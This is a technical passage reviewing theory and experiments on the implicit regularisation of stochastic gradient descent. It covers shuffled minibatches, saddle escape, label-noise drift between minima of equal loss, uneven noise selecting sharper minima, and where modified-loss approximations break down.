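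Beneventano expands in powers of the gradient only, so he still needs mη times the gradient to be small, but mη times the Hessian need not be.

Suppose each batch loss is close to quadratic over the region that one epoch covers. If d is the displacement from the start of the epoch, a step on batch k changes it to (I − ηHₖ)d − ηgₖ, where I is the identity matrix. Chaining m such steps gives

θₘ − θ = −η Σₖ (I − ηHₘ₋₁) … (I − ηHₖ₊₁) gₖ.

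Each term contains one batch gradient but can contain many factors of ηH, so nothing here requires mηH to be small.

With independent draws, the average of each product is the product of the averages, and the result is m steps of full-batch gradient descent. Under shuffling, gₖ and the later Hessians always come from different batches, which makes them slightly dependent and leaves a remainder. Beneventano's Theorem 2 describes it. On average, an epoch of shuffled SGD ends where m steps of gradient descent would end, plus an extra displacement. Along the i-th eigenvector of H, this displacement is

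−(η/B) Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ ∂ᵢCⱼⱼ.

Here Cⱼⱼ is the variance, over the training examples, of the gradient's component along eigenvector j, and ∂ᵢ is the derivative along eigenvector i. The weights Sᵢⱼ depend on the curvatures. The extra displacement is therefore one step, with learning rate η/B, on a regulariser that penalises disagreement between the examples' gradients. (Beneventano writes B − 1 instead of B, which would make the step infinite for batches of one example. The small-step formula shows that it should be B.)

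Theorem 2 assumes that mη∇L is small and that the examples' Hessians do not differ too much. More exactly, the matrix

((mη)²/2N) × (mean of the squared Hessians − H²)

must give a small vector when it multiplies g. Theorem 3 drops this second condition, at the price of a messier result. The single extra step becomes a sum of m − 1 steps, each with its own weights and its own product of batch Hessians in front, and the regularisers also contain the full gradient. Both theorems allow a relative error of order mη∇L + 1/N. They also cover training that shuffles the data only once, provided the average runs over that shuffle.

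The baseline here is gradient descent rather than gradient flow, so it already includes the effects of gradient descent's own finite steps, such as that of the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖².

### How curvature weakens the push

The weights have a simple origin. An early batch moves the parameters along direction j. Each later step multiplies that displacement by 1 − ηλⱼ, until some other batch evaluates its gradient at the displaced point. The change in that gradient pushes the parameters along direction i, and each remaining step of the epoch multiplies this push by 1 − ηλᵢ. Adding up all pairs of batches gives

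Sᵢⱼ = (η/2m) Σ (1 − ηλⱼ)ˢ (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ,

where the sum runs over all whole numbers s and t from zero upwards with s + t ≤ m − 2. This is Beneventano's formula in a different arrangement.

A direction is flat if mηλ is close to zero and steep if it is much larger than 1. If both directions are flat, each of the m(m − 1)/2 terms is 1, so the weight is about mη/4. In a steep direction, gradient descent erases most of the displacement before the epoch ends. The table gives the approximate weights, and its last column is for mηλ = 100 in the steep directions.

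| Direction of the push (i) | Direction of the gradient noise (j) | Weight Sᵢⱼ | Fraction of full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | flat | mη/4 | 1 |
| steep | flat | 1/(2λᵢ) | 0.02 |
| flat | steep | 1/(2λⱼ) | 0.02 |
| steep | steep | 1/(2mηλᵢλⱼ) | 0.0002 |

Where the curvature is negative, displacements grow instead of shrinking, and the weight grows exponentially with mη|λ|.

Beneventano summarises the weights as a projection onto the flat directions. In this summary, shuffled SGD behaves like independent-batch SGD where the loss is steep and reduces gradient variance where the loss is flat. But as the table shows, a push along a flat direction has full strength only if the noise it reduces also lies in flat directions.

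The small-step theorem returns when mηλ is small in every direction. All the weights are then mη/4, and the extra displacement becomes

−(η/B)(mη/4)∇Γ = −mη∇[(η/4B)Γ],

which is what the variance penalty of Smith and colleagues produces over a time mη, for batches much smaller than the dataset. The first correction is a factor of 1 − mηλ/3 when one of the two directions is flat, so at mηλ = 0.1 the penalty has lost only about 3% of its strength.

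At larger values of mηλ, the difference can be substantial. Suppose an epoch of the earlier two-batch example, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and (3/2)(θ + 1)², contains 100 batches of each kind. At η = 0.1, mη is 20 and mηλ is 40. The small-step modified loss does not depend on the number of batches, so its minimum is still at −0.533. But the average position at the end of an epoch settles at −0.5019, close to the minimum of L at −0.5, and Beneventano's weights give the same value. The small-step formula overstates the shift from −0.5 about eighteenfold.

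### Which gradients have to be small?

Beneventano defends the condition on mη∇L as the mildest one possible for a local analysis. The product shrinks late in training because the full gradient ∇L approaches zero and most schedules lower η. But the proof drops terms that contain two or more *batch* gradients, and batch gradients stay large at a minimum of L unless the model fits every example. If it does, the regulariser no longer has any effect.

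The dropped terms contain third derivatives of the loss, so they vanish in the quadratic example above. They can matter a lot in a curved valley, which affects the first consequence that Beneventano draws.

He considers a point where the full gradient is zero and a unit vector v along which the Hessian is zero. Define

u = mean over examples of v · (H_z g_z),

where g_z and H_z are the gradient and Hessian on example z. If u is not zero and the third derivatives are bounded nearby, his Proposition 4 says that shuffled SGD drifts along v. By the formula above, the drift covers a distance of mη²|u|/(2B) per epoch at full strength, so it takes

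2B/(mη²|u|)

epochs to travel a distance of 1. (The proposition has an extra factor of mη in the denominator, but its own appendix does not.) With the CIFAR-10 settings from the table and |u| = 1, this is about 16 epochs at η = 0.1 and about 164,000 at η = 0.001.

Beneventano concludes that shuffled SGD crosses flat regions faster than SGD with independent batches, because independent batches produce no drift on average. We can check this in the two-parameter model with output abx. The targets are still 1.5 and 0.5, which leave residuals of ±0.5 at the minima of L, but there are now 100 examples of each. With one example per batch and η = 0.01, mη = 2.

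In this model, a step on one example multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², however the example was chosen. The imbalance therefore shrinks by about 0.5% per epoch under either sampling scheme. The choice of scheme affects this rate only by changing the average of r², which differs by at most about 1% here. Beneventano's formula gives the right speed, but shuffling doesn't cause it.

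The theorem's condition fails here, so this example does not contradict it. At (2, 0.5) the full gradient is zero, but the gradient on each example has length 1.03, so mη times that gradient has length about 2. The terms that the proof drops move independent-batch SGD along the valley too.

Beneventano's plots of a similar model do show shuffled SGD approaching the lowest-norm solution faster and with smaller oscillations. However, the dataset in those plots has only three examples, so an epoch has at most three batches, and shuffling makes them depend on each other much more strongly than it would if there were 200.

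A second experiment uses a small ReLU network that fits a W-shaped curve. Full-batch gradient descent gets stuck in a poor local minimum in under 400 steps. From there, SGD with batches of one or two examples escapes and reaches a global minimum, both with shuffling and with independent batches, though shuffling is faster. This shows that minibatch noise can move the network out of a flat region where gradient descent stops. It is weaker evidence for Beneventano's mechanism, since SGD with independent batches also reaches a global minimum.

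### Leaving a saddle

At a saddle point, the full gradient is zero but the curvature is negative in some direction. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never leaves. To the order of the theorem, the average position of SGD with independent batches doesn't leave either. The extra step of shuffled SGD is generally not zero at a saddle, so its average position moves away, and the negative curvature then makes its distance from the saddle grow exponentially.

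For a direction v with curvature λ < 0, Beneventano's Proposition 6 again requires bounded third derivatives and a non-zero u. Up to constants, the number of epochs needed is

ln(B/(η(mη)²|u|)) / (mη|λ|).

He contrasts this 1/|λ| scaling with published rates of 1/λ² steps for gradient descent with added noise and 1/|λ|^3.5 steps for SGD with independent batches.

The published rates are not directly comparable with Proposition 6, because they are bounds that hold for a wide class of functions, while the proposition is a calculation near one saddle. The proposition also counts epochs, whereas the published rates count steps. Once anything has moved the parameters off the saddle, even plain gradient descent needs only about 1/(η|λ|) steps to multiply their distance from it by e.

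Even when shuffling makes SGD drift away from a saddle, independent draws can move it away faster. Suppose two batches have losses z and −z − z² along a direction z, so that L = −½z², and SGD starts at the saddle, z = 0, with η = 0.1. Under shuffling, the average position moves to −0.01 after one epoch, and the root-mean-square distance from the saddle passes 1 after 17 epochs. With independent draws, the average position stays at zero, but the scatter is much larger, and the root-mean-square distance passes 1 after 16 steps, or 8 epochs.

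The condition on u also fails if the model fits every example at the saddle, because every g_z is then zero and so is u. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*. They describe Beneventano's result as local, because it shows that a run leaves a given saddle but not that runs avoid converging to saddles in general. They prove, without any condition on u, that shuffled SGD has probability zero of converging to a saddle with negative curvature if the starting point comes from a distribution with a density.

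Their proof relies on the random starting point and holds for every sequence of shuffles. It gives no escape time, and it needs learning rates that decay and satisfy mηℓ ≤ 1/4, where ℓ bounds how fast each batch gradient can change. This condition again requires the updates of one epoch to add up to a small step, which Beneventano wanted to avoid assuming.

Beneventano cautions that the extra step can also cancel the gradient descent step at points where L has no saddle, and that shuffled SGD may get stuck there.

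### Sharpness below the edge of stability

In full-batch training, sharpness often climbs to about 2/η and stays near that value. In minibatch training it usually levels off lower. In Proposition 8, Beneventano attributes this to the extra step. If two curvatures exceed 1/η and the noise along one eigenvector increases as the parameters move along the other, the extra step is supposed to become larger than m steps of gradient descent once the larger curvature exceeds 1/η by a margin that depends on the gradient and the noise. The change would be abrupt, since for CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01 and B = 64, a rise in sharpness of about 0.6 past that threshold would make the extra step larger than the gradient descent steps by a factor of order 1/η = 100.

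The argument depends on a factor of 1 + (−ηλᵢ)ᵐ in the weight for two steep directions. This factor grows exponentially in magnitude with m once ηλᵢ exceeds 1, but it comes from an approximation to the sum for Sᵢⱼ, and the sum itself does not grow this way. If both curvatures lie between 0 and 2/η, every 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so no term can exceed 1 and the weight cannot exceed its value in flat directions. With m = 10 and ηλ = 1.5 in both directions, the sum is 0.46, while the approximation gives 26. Proposition 8 therefore does not follow from the theorem's weights.

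Beneventano lists exceptions to the proposition. For example, it does not apply to linear regression or when only one curvature exceeds 1/η.

His later work offers a different explanation. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measure the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient:

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖².

In image classifiers trained on parts of CIFAR-10, this quantity rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size Andreyev and Beneventano tried, while the full-batch sharpness settled at a lower level. Raising the learning rate mid-training caused a spike in the loss even though the full-batch sharpness was below the new 2/η. Gradient descent with added Gaussian noise did not reproduce the lower level of full-batch sharpness. This account depends on how much the Hessian varies between batches and does not require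 the drift from shuffling. Andreyev and Beneventano left open what sets the level of the full-batch sharpness, a question that *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) claims to resolve.

### From one epoch to a whole run

Beneventano's theorems describe the expected movement over one epoch from a known starting point. The regulariser's weights depend on the Hessian at that point, so the regulariser changes from epoch to epoch, and he could not combine the steps into a single modified loss. He suggests that no such loss may exist, since other work has found that SGD can cycle. He also could not identify the minima that SGD reaches. His error estimate relies partly on what he calls heuristics about the size of third derivatives in neural networks.

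Averages also leave out the scatter between runs. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) compares repeated training runs of a network on MNIST that start from the same point and use the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. Shuffling greatly reduced the variance between runs and introduced correlations between successive updates.

Little of the theory for whole runs of shuffled SGD covers epochs whose updates add up to a large step. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) replaces the shuffled noise with a continuous random process and focuses on large samples. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) proves results for large steps with independent batches, but leaves shuffling to future work because its proofs require each batch to be independent of earlier ones.

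## Which minima does minibatch training favour among those with equal loss?

Neither L nor the full-batch penalty can rank the points on a manifold of minima, but the spread of the per-example gradients can. For batches of B independent examples, the entropic loss on the manifold is

L + (η/4B) Γ(θ),

and the gradient variance Γ usually differs from one minimum to the next. If training follows this loss, it should drift along the manifold towards the minima where the examples disagree least.

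If the model fits every example exactly, Γ is zero everywhere on the manifold and this preference disappears. Label noise restores it, whether training adds new random errors to the labels at every step or the targets contain fixed errors that the model cannot fit.

### When low gradient variance means low curvature

For squared loss, Γ has a simple relation to curvature. Take the loss ½‖y − f(x, θ)‖² on an example with input x and target y. Suppose that at a minimum the residual r = y − f is pure label noise, with mean zero, covariance Σ and no dependence on x. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The gradient on the example is −Jᵀr, and averaging its squared length gives

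Γ = E tr(Σ JJᵀ).

The Hessian of L has two parts. One is E[JᵀJ]. The other multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the residuals, and it averages to zero because the noise has mean zero whatever the input. Hence

tr H = E tr(JJᵀ).

With a single output, or with several outputs whose noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance (Σ = σ²I), the gradient variance is Γ = σ² tr H. The entropic loss on the manifold is then L + (ησ²/4B) tr H, and minimising the gradient variance is the same as minimising the trace of the Hessian.

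Γ and tr H are less closely linked when some outputs are noisier than others. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) bounds Γ between tr H times the smallest noise variance and tr H times the largest, although the printed inequality swaps Γ and tr H. When one output is a hundred times noisier than another, the bound allows the two quantities to rank minima quite differently. Noise that depends on the input has a similar effect even with one output. If only some inputs have noisy targets, Γ measures the output's sensitivity at those inputs, while tr H measures it at all inputs.

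### How zero-mean noise produces a drift

Batch noise can push the parameters steadily in one direction even though its average is zero. In the earlier valley L = ½λ(s)z², where s runs along the floor and z across it, the noise keeps z fluctuating around zero. The slope of L in the s direction is ½λ′(s)z², where λ′ is the derivative of λ. Because z is squared, displacements to either side push s towards the wider part of the valley, and the pushes add up.

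Suppose the z-component of the batch gradient has noise variance C. Each step multiplies z by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²C, so the variance of z settles at

ηC / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

For small η this is about ηC/(2λ), and the average velocity along the floor is −(η/4)(C/λ)λ′. Label noise of variance σ² in one output gives C = σ²λ/B, which makes the velocity −(ησ²/4B)λ′. This is steepest descent on the penalty (ησ²/4B) tr H, so the direct calculation agrees with the entropic loss for label noise.

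Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found this mechanism in neural networks. In steep directions the parameters behave like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a pull back towards a centre. They spread over a distance of order √η, and the second-order effect of that spread moves them along the flat directions. The proof covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the regulariser falls by an amount of order η^0.4, so the movement it establishes tends to zero as η → 0.

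Damian, Ma and Lee, in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, chain many such local arguments together. They prove that SGD with fresh label noise comes close to a stationary point of L + (ησ²/B)R, where

R = −(1/2η) tr log(I − ηH/2).

For small η, R tends to ¼ tr H. At larger η, R weights steep directions more heavily because of the factor 2 − ηλ in the variance of z. At ηλ = 1, the pull towards lower curvature is twice what the trace alone would give. The theorem allows learning rates up to a fixed margin below 2 divided by a bound on the sharpness, and assumes a start very close to a point of near-zero loss. It guarantees that the run passes near a stationary point within a polynomial number of steps. That point need not be the flattest minimum, and the run may leave it again.

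Li, Wang and Arora, in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, instead take the limit η → 0 and describe the whole path over order η^(−2) steps. Their limit allows any noise covariance. If the noise pushes along the manifold, the parameters move randomly along it as well as drifting. They apply the result to a linear model whose coefficients are built from products of parameters, and in which only k of the d inputs matter. Training with label noise recovers the right coefficients from order k ln d examples, however large the starting weights, while full-batch gradient descent from large starting weights needs order d examples.

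Allowing any covariance matters because whether the drift agrees with the entropic loss depends on the noise. Suppose half the examples have loss ½λ(s)z² + cz and the other half have ½λ(s)z² − cz. The gradient variance is c² everywhere on the floor, so the entropic loss is constant there. But with independent batches of one example, C = c² and the velocity is −(ηc²/4)λ′/λ, so SGD descends log λ and drifts towards lower curvature. Reshuffling keeps z much closer to zero, and when mηλ is small it reduces this drift to about mηλ/3 of its size. For independent batches, Γ therefore does not in general determine where the parameters go, but in a large class of models it does determine an important part of the motion.

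### An exact law along symmetries

Recall the symmetries that multiply θ by e^(sA), with A symmetric, and leave the loss on every example unchanged. Each batch gradient g_B is then perpendicular to Aθ, so g_BᵀAθ = 0. After one SGD step,

(θ − ηg_B)ᵀA(θ − ηg_B) = θᵀAθ − 2ηg_BᵀAθ + η²g_BᵀAg_B,

and the middle term is zero, which leaves the exact change of η²g_BᵀAg_B. This holds at any learning rate and for any way of choosing the batch.

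Ziyin and colleagues calculate how the entropic loss changes along the same symmetry. Differentiating g_BᵀAθ = 0 with respect to θ gives H_BAθ = −Ag_B. The gradient of the penalty (η/4)E‖g_B‖² is (η/2)E[H_Bg_B], and its product with Aθ is

(η/2) E[(Aθ)ᵀH_Bg_B] = −(η/2) E[g_BᵀAg_B].

The loss L contributes nothing in this direction. The quantity θᵀAθ changes at the rate 2(Aθ)ᵀ(dθ/dt), so under the flow it changes at the rate ηE[g_BᵀAg_B]. Over a time η, the resulting change matches the average of the exact law to leading order.

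Suppose the two-parameter model has noisy labels, with x = 1, an average target of 1 and noise variance σ². On the valley floor ab = 1, each step on a single example multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²σ² on average. The imbalance therefore shrinks towards zero, where the trace of the Hessian is smallest. From (2, 0.5) with σ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the imbalance takes about 90,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. By then the trace has fallen from 4.25 to 2.03, close to its minimum of 2.

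### Learning the identity

Arditi, Xie, Bau and Ziyin test predictions of this kind in *Learning the identity*. Their network is

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x,

a linear version of a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The targets are y = x + ε, with fresh Gaussian inputs and fresh noise ε at every step. The best the network can do is copy its input, and the obvious way is to set both corrections to zero. But with M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂, every pair of matrices with M₂M₁ = I has the same expected loss.

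In one dimension the layers are numbers m₁ and m₂, and the minima form the hyperbola m₁m₂ = 1. The loss has no factor of ½, so with unit variances the expected squared gradient on the hyperbola is 4(m₁² + m₂²), which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In four runs with η = 0.01 and one example per batch, SGD quickly reached the hyperbola and then moved slowly along it to one of these two points. Under the exact law, the difference m₁² − m₂² shrinks by an average factor of 1 − 4η² per step, so it takes about 2,500 steps to fall by a factor of e.

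With d dimensions, let the noise variance in direction i be vᵢ, and let the variances average 1. If the first layer stretches direction i by aᵢ and the second layer undoes this, the gradient variance is

Γ = 4d Σᵢ (aᵢ² + vᵢ/aᵢ²).

The aᵢ² terms come from the second layer, whose gradient grows with the signal it receives. The vᵢ/aᵢ² terms come from the first layer, whose gradient contains the noise passed back through the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the fourth-root law already mentioned for two directions,

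aᵢ = vᵢ^(1/4).

The full matrix calculation confirms this. At the minimum of Γ, M₁ᵀM₁ is the square root of the noise covariance, so the singular values of M₁ (its stretching factors) are the fourth roots of the noise variances. The hidden layer can still be rotated or reflected in any way, because M₂ can undo the change.

The main experiments used d = 16 and no weight decay unless stated.

| Test | η | B | Runs | Outcome |
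|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, 2 million steps | 0.02 | 64 | 16 | M₁ close to a rotation or reflection |
| Uneven noise | 0.005 | 16 | 5 | Singular values of M₁ close to vᵢ^(1/4) |
| Three layers, uneven noise, 1.5 million steps | 0.02 | 64 | 6 | Fourth-root pattern in the first and last layers only |
| Factored weights, 800,000 steps | 0.02 | 64 | 6 per noise setting | Corrections close to zero |

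Arditi and colleagues also tested every combination of three learning rates (0.0025 to 0.01) and three batch sizes (8 to 32), with ten runs for each. The time-averaged M₁ᵀM₁ differed from the prediction by 0.5% to 4.8%, whereas the zero-correction solution would have been off by 58.5%.

Weight decay adds a penalty μ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), which is smallest when both corrections are zero. With equal noise, the penalty only determines the otherwise free rotation, and in the runs with μ = 0.01 the layers moved close to the identity. With uneven noise, the noise and the penalty favour different values of aᵢ, and each aᵢ should end strictly between vᵢ^(1/4) and 1. For example, if μ = ηd/B and vᵢ = 0.1, the predicted value is 0.80, compared with 0.56 without weight decay. The measured singular values closely matched such predictions. No finite amount of weight decay makes the zero-correction solution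 optimal unless the noise is equal in all directions.

In a three-layer chain, the predicted singular values are vᵢ^(1/4)/√c in the first layer, c in the middle one and 1/(vᵢ^(1/4)√c) in the last, where c is the cube root of the average of √vᵢ. Because the middle layer's singular values are all equal, it is a rotation or reflection times a constant. The noise pattern enters at the first layer, and only the last layer removes it. Networks with four and five layers showed the same structure (d = 8, six runs each).

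The networks in the last row of the table differ only in how they store their corrections. If Wₗ = AₗBₗ, with both factors trainable, the network can still represent the same functions, but the gradient for Aₗ now contains Bₗ as a factor, and vice versa. When all the factors are zero, every per-example gradient is zero however noisy the labels are, and this is the only point on the manifold where Γ vanishes. Both kinds of network started from the same nonzero corrections. The direct networks ended with corrections about as large as the input (0.91 times its size with equal noise, 1.20 with uneven noise, summed over the two layers), while the factored networks ended with corrections 0.0016 times its size. With ReLU activations, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.80 for direct weights and about 0.003 for factored ones.

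All these predictions come from minimising the entropic loss on the manifold, and Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD converges to the minimisers. In one experiment, it clearly did not. They gave the inputs, as well as the noise, an uneven covariance and rotated its axes relative to those of the noise, in two dimensions with B = 8 and eight runs per setting. The predictions held well when the axes coincided. At 45 degrees, where the two covariance matrices do not commute, the learned M₁ᵀM₁ was further from the prediction. The gap persisted when they lowered η from 0.02 to 0.005 and raised the number of steps from 400,000 to 6.4 million to compensate, so a finite learning rate does not seem to be the cause. The gap also widened as the covariances became more uneven.

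Arditi and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The exact law allows one because it covers stretches of the hidden layer, for which A is symmetric, but not rotations, for which A is antisymmetric and θᵀAθ is always zero. If the noise made the hidden layer rotate steadily, the quantities in the law would have to rotate with it, and M₁ᵀM₁ could settle away from the minimum of Γ.

### Balanced gradients between layers

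The same law applies to ordinary ReLU networks (without biases), because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing another's by it leaves the output unchanged. For layers i and j, θᵀAθ is ‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖², and g_BᵀAg_B is ‖gᵢ‖² − ‖gⱼ‖², where gᵢ is the batch gradient for layer i. The layer-balance theorem of Ziyin and colleagues states that at every local minimum of the entropic loss with weight decay μ,

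η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 4μ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²).

Without weight decay, all layers have the same expected squared gradient. The exact law for SGD supports this conclusion without using the entropic loss. If training reaches a steady state in which the average of ‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖² no longer changes, the squared gradients of layers i and j must be equal on average, at any learning rate.

To test the theorem, Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST images for 10,000 steps, with η = 0.01 and B = 200. The targets were the outputs of a second, randomly chosen network plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the layers' squared gradients fell along with their sum and was unrelated to the training loss. The difference also approached zero in four-layer linear and ReLU networks.

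This is weaker support than it looks, because the difference can never exceed the sum, so the two would tend to decrease together under almost any theory. A ratio approaching 1 would be better evidence. The run was also short for this mechanism. With η = 0.01, 10,000 steps change ‖W₁‖² − ‖W₂‖² by only about the average difference in squared gradients, since η² × 10,000 = 1.

The entropic loss also has at most one minimum along each symmetry of this kind, unless it is constant there. Moving from θ to e^(sA)θ turns each batch gradient g_B into e^(−sA)g_B, so the penalty is a sum of exponentials in s, which is convex. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) calls these minima noise equilibria and concludes that SGD reaches solutions that do not depend on initialisation, whereas those of gradient descent do. This is only partly true of the identity network.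 Its singular values do not depend on the starting point, but the free rotation and the sign of the determinant of M₁ do. No continuous path on the manifold connects solutions whose determinants have opposite signs.

### Uneven noise selects sharper minima

Researchers often summarise results like these by saying that SGD prefers flat minima. Beneventano writes that shuffled SGD moves towards the minimum with the lower trace of gradient covariance, "so the flatter one". But when label noise is stronger in some outputs than in others, the minimum with the lower trace need not be the flatter one.

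This is easy to calculate for the two-dimensional identity network. Here the two noise variances sum to 2, and the loss again includes the factor ½. The flattest minima have aᵢ = 1 in both directions, and their Hessian trace and gradient variance are both 8. The table shows the minimum with the lowest gradient variance.

| Noise variances | Factors a₁, a₂ | Gradient variance | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
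| 1 and 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 and 1.9 | 0.56, 1.17 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.01 and 1.99 | 0.32, 1.19 | 6.0 | 24.4 |
| 0.0001 and 1.9999 | 0.10, 1.19 | 5.7 | 204 |

In the last row, SGD would favour a minimum with 25 times the trace because its gradient variance is lower, though by less than a third. The second layer multiplies the low-noise direction by 10, which makes the output very sensitive there, but the residuals in that direction are so small that this sensitivity barely affects the gradients.

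Xu and colleagues solve the problem for linear networks with D layers and a general linear target. Let κ be the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. At the minimum of the entropic loss, for small η, the trace lies between D√κ and Dκ, up to constants that depend on the data. It equals the smallest possible trace only if the noise is equal in all outputs. The final trace does not depend on the initial weights, so sharpness increases in a run that starts with small weights and decreases in one that starts with large weights. The change in curvature during a single run is therefore little evidence of which minima SGD prefers.

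Xu and colleagues ran regression and classification experiments on linear, fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks. In all of them, the final trace rose as the label noise became more uneven. It levelled off when the noise was very uneven, which they attribute to the very long training needed to reach the sharpest solutions. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the trace stopped rising. This is good evidence that minibatch noise drives this kind of sharpening, unlike the sharpening seen in full-batch training. They suggest that language models may also sharpen this way, because words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they do not test this on real text.

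Like the identity study, their theory finds the minimisers of the entropic loss but does not prove that SGD reaches them. It also uses the formula for unequal covariances that failed when the input and noise axes did not line up.

### The same functions with different parameters

The choice of parameters can remove the conflict between flatness and gradient variance. In the factored identity network, the zero-correction solution has no gradient variance, and its Hessian is also zero because the expected loss near that point grows only with the fourth power of the factors. Uneven noise that would drive the direct network to a sharp minimum therefore drives the factored network to a flat one, although both networks can represent the same functions.

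Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, use this freedom deliberately. They choose the parametrisation so that SGD will prefer a given kind of solution. Writing each coefficient of a linear model as w = uv gives the familiar imbalance law and a preference for coefficients near zero. To favour the values +1 and −1, they instead write

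w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

At u = 0 and v = ±1, w equals ±1 and its derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero. The gradient for that coefficient is therefore zero on every example, whatever the residual, as in the factored identity network. The paper's own argument for the preference is based on how much parameter space corresponds to each value of w once training has settled into balance. It assumes that w changes much faster than the quantity that gradient flow would conserve.

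They tested the design on an Ising model, a physics model of interacting spins. With 60 spins there are 1,770 pairwise couplings, each +1 or −1, and SGD had to recover them from 1,062 energy measurements. Infinitely many sets of real-valued couplings fit that data. Ordinary regression had a total error of 893, or about 0.5 per coupling. The new parametrisation recovered every coupling to within rounding error in each of ten runs, and so did ordinary regression with an explicit penalty favouring ±1.

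Aladrah and colleagues added fresh noise to the targets only for the new parametrisation, to keep the drift going once the model fitted the measurements. They also tuned all three methods against the true couplings, which would be unknown in a real inference problem. The test shows that a parametrisation can replace an explicit penalty when the form of the answer is known in advance. Flatness is also a poor description of what SGD selects, since reparametrising the same set of functions changes both the curvature and the preferred solution.

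## At what learning rate does the modified loss stop describing training?

There is no single learning rate, because the limit depends on the product ηλ of the learning rate and the curvature. On a parabola, the series behind the modified loss stops converging at ηλ = 1, while gradient descent itself converges until ηλ = 2. For neural networks the second number matters more, because training often raises the sharpness to about 2/η and then keeps it there. (Everything here concerns full batches. Shuffled minibatches also need a small mη.)

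### The parabola at large steps

For L = ½λθ², the flow that passes through the gradient descent steps follows a modified loss with curvature −ln(1 − ηλ)/η. The series for this curvature in powers of η converges only for ηλ below 1. The table shows the factor by which one gradient descent step, or a flow of duration η, multiplies θ.

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow on L | Flow on the first-order modified loss |
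|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.407 | 0.271 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.0 | −1.000 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 2.5 | −1.500 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At ηλ = 0.9 the series still converges, but its first correction alone is no longer enough to describe training accurately. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step lands on the other side of the minimum, closer than before. No real one-dimensional flow whose velocity depends only on position can reproduce these steps, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where its velocity is zero.

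At ηλ = 1.5, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.5, but the first-order prediction is +0.07. Further terms make the prediction worse, giving 0.02 at second order and 0.007 at third, because every term adds curvature and moves the prediction closer to zero. At ηλ = 2.5, gradient descent diverges while the modified flow goes almost straight to the minimum. Rosca and colleagues show that the flow lowers every quadratic loss that has a minimum, wherever the series is cut off, so it cannot reproduce this divergence.

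When ηλ is between 1 and 2, however, the error has little lasting effect on a quadratic. After ten steps at ηλ = 1.5, gradient descent's distance from the minimum is less than 0.1% of its starting distance, and the modified flow is even closer. The error does not affect the other directions. When ηλ is above 2, the error grows with every step.

### A bound for general losses

For losses that are not quadratic, Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem of Hairer and Lubich. Suppose that ∇L is analytic and no longer than M within a distance R of the starting point. Then for learning rates below

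η₀ = CR/M,

there is a place to cut off the series so that the truncated flow is exponentially close to the steps. The constant C depends only on the numerical method. On the parabola, M is λ(|θ₀| + R), so R/M is always less than 1/λ, and the bound can never allow ηλ to exceed C.

The best place to cut off the series may come after the first correction, so the theorem does not guarantee that the first correction is enough. Barrett and Dherin call the range of learning rates where the approximation holds the moderate regime. They consider its exact upper limit hard to calculate, but infer from their experiments that the regime overlaps substantially with the learning rates people use. The bound also applies only near one point, so a learning rate that satisfies it at the start of training can violate it later if the sharpness rises.

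ReLU networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumption over any ball that contains a kink. Each pair of a hidden unit and a training example gives a boundary in parameter space, where that unit's input on that example is zero. A network with 2,000 hidden units and 60,000 training examples has up to 120 million such boundaries. The ball's radius R cannot exceed the distance to the nearest boundary, so the largest learning rate the theorem covers shrinks to zero as the parameters approach a boundary.

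The approximation can still hold at some kinks. If the gradient jumps by J mid-step, gradient descent deviates from the flow by at most about ηJ. One example contributes only 1/N of the full loss, so J is usually small, and many small jumps may act much like ordinary curvature. But the error is of order η, and no term in the series accounts for it.

### How training reaches the edge

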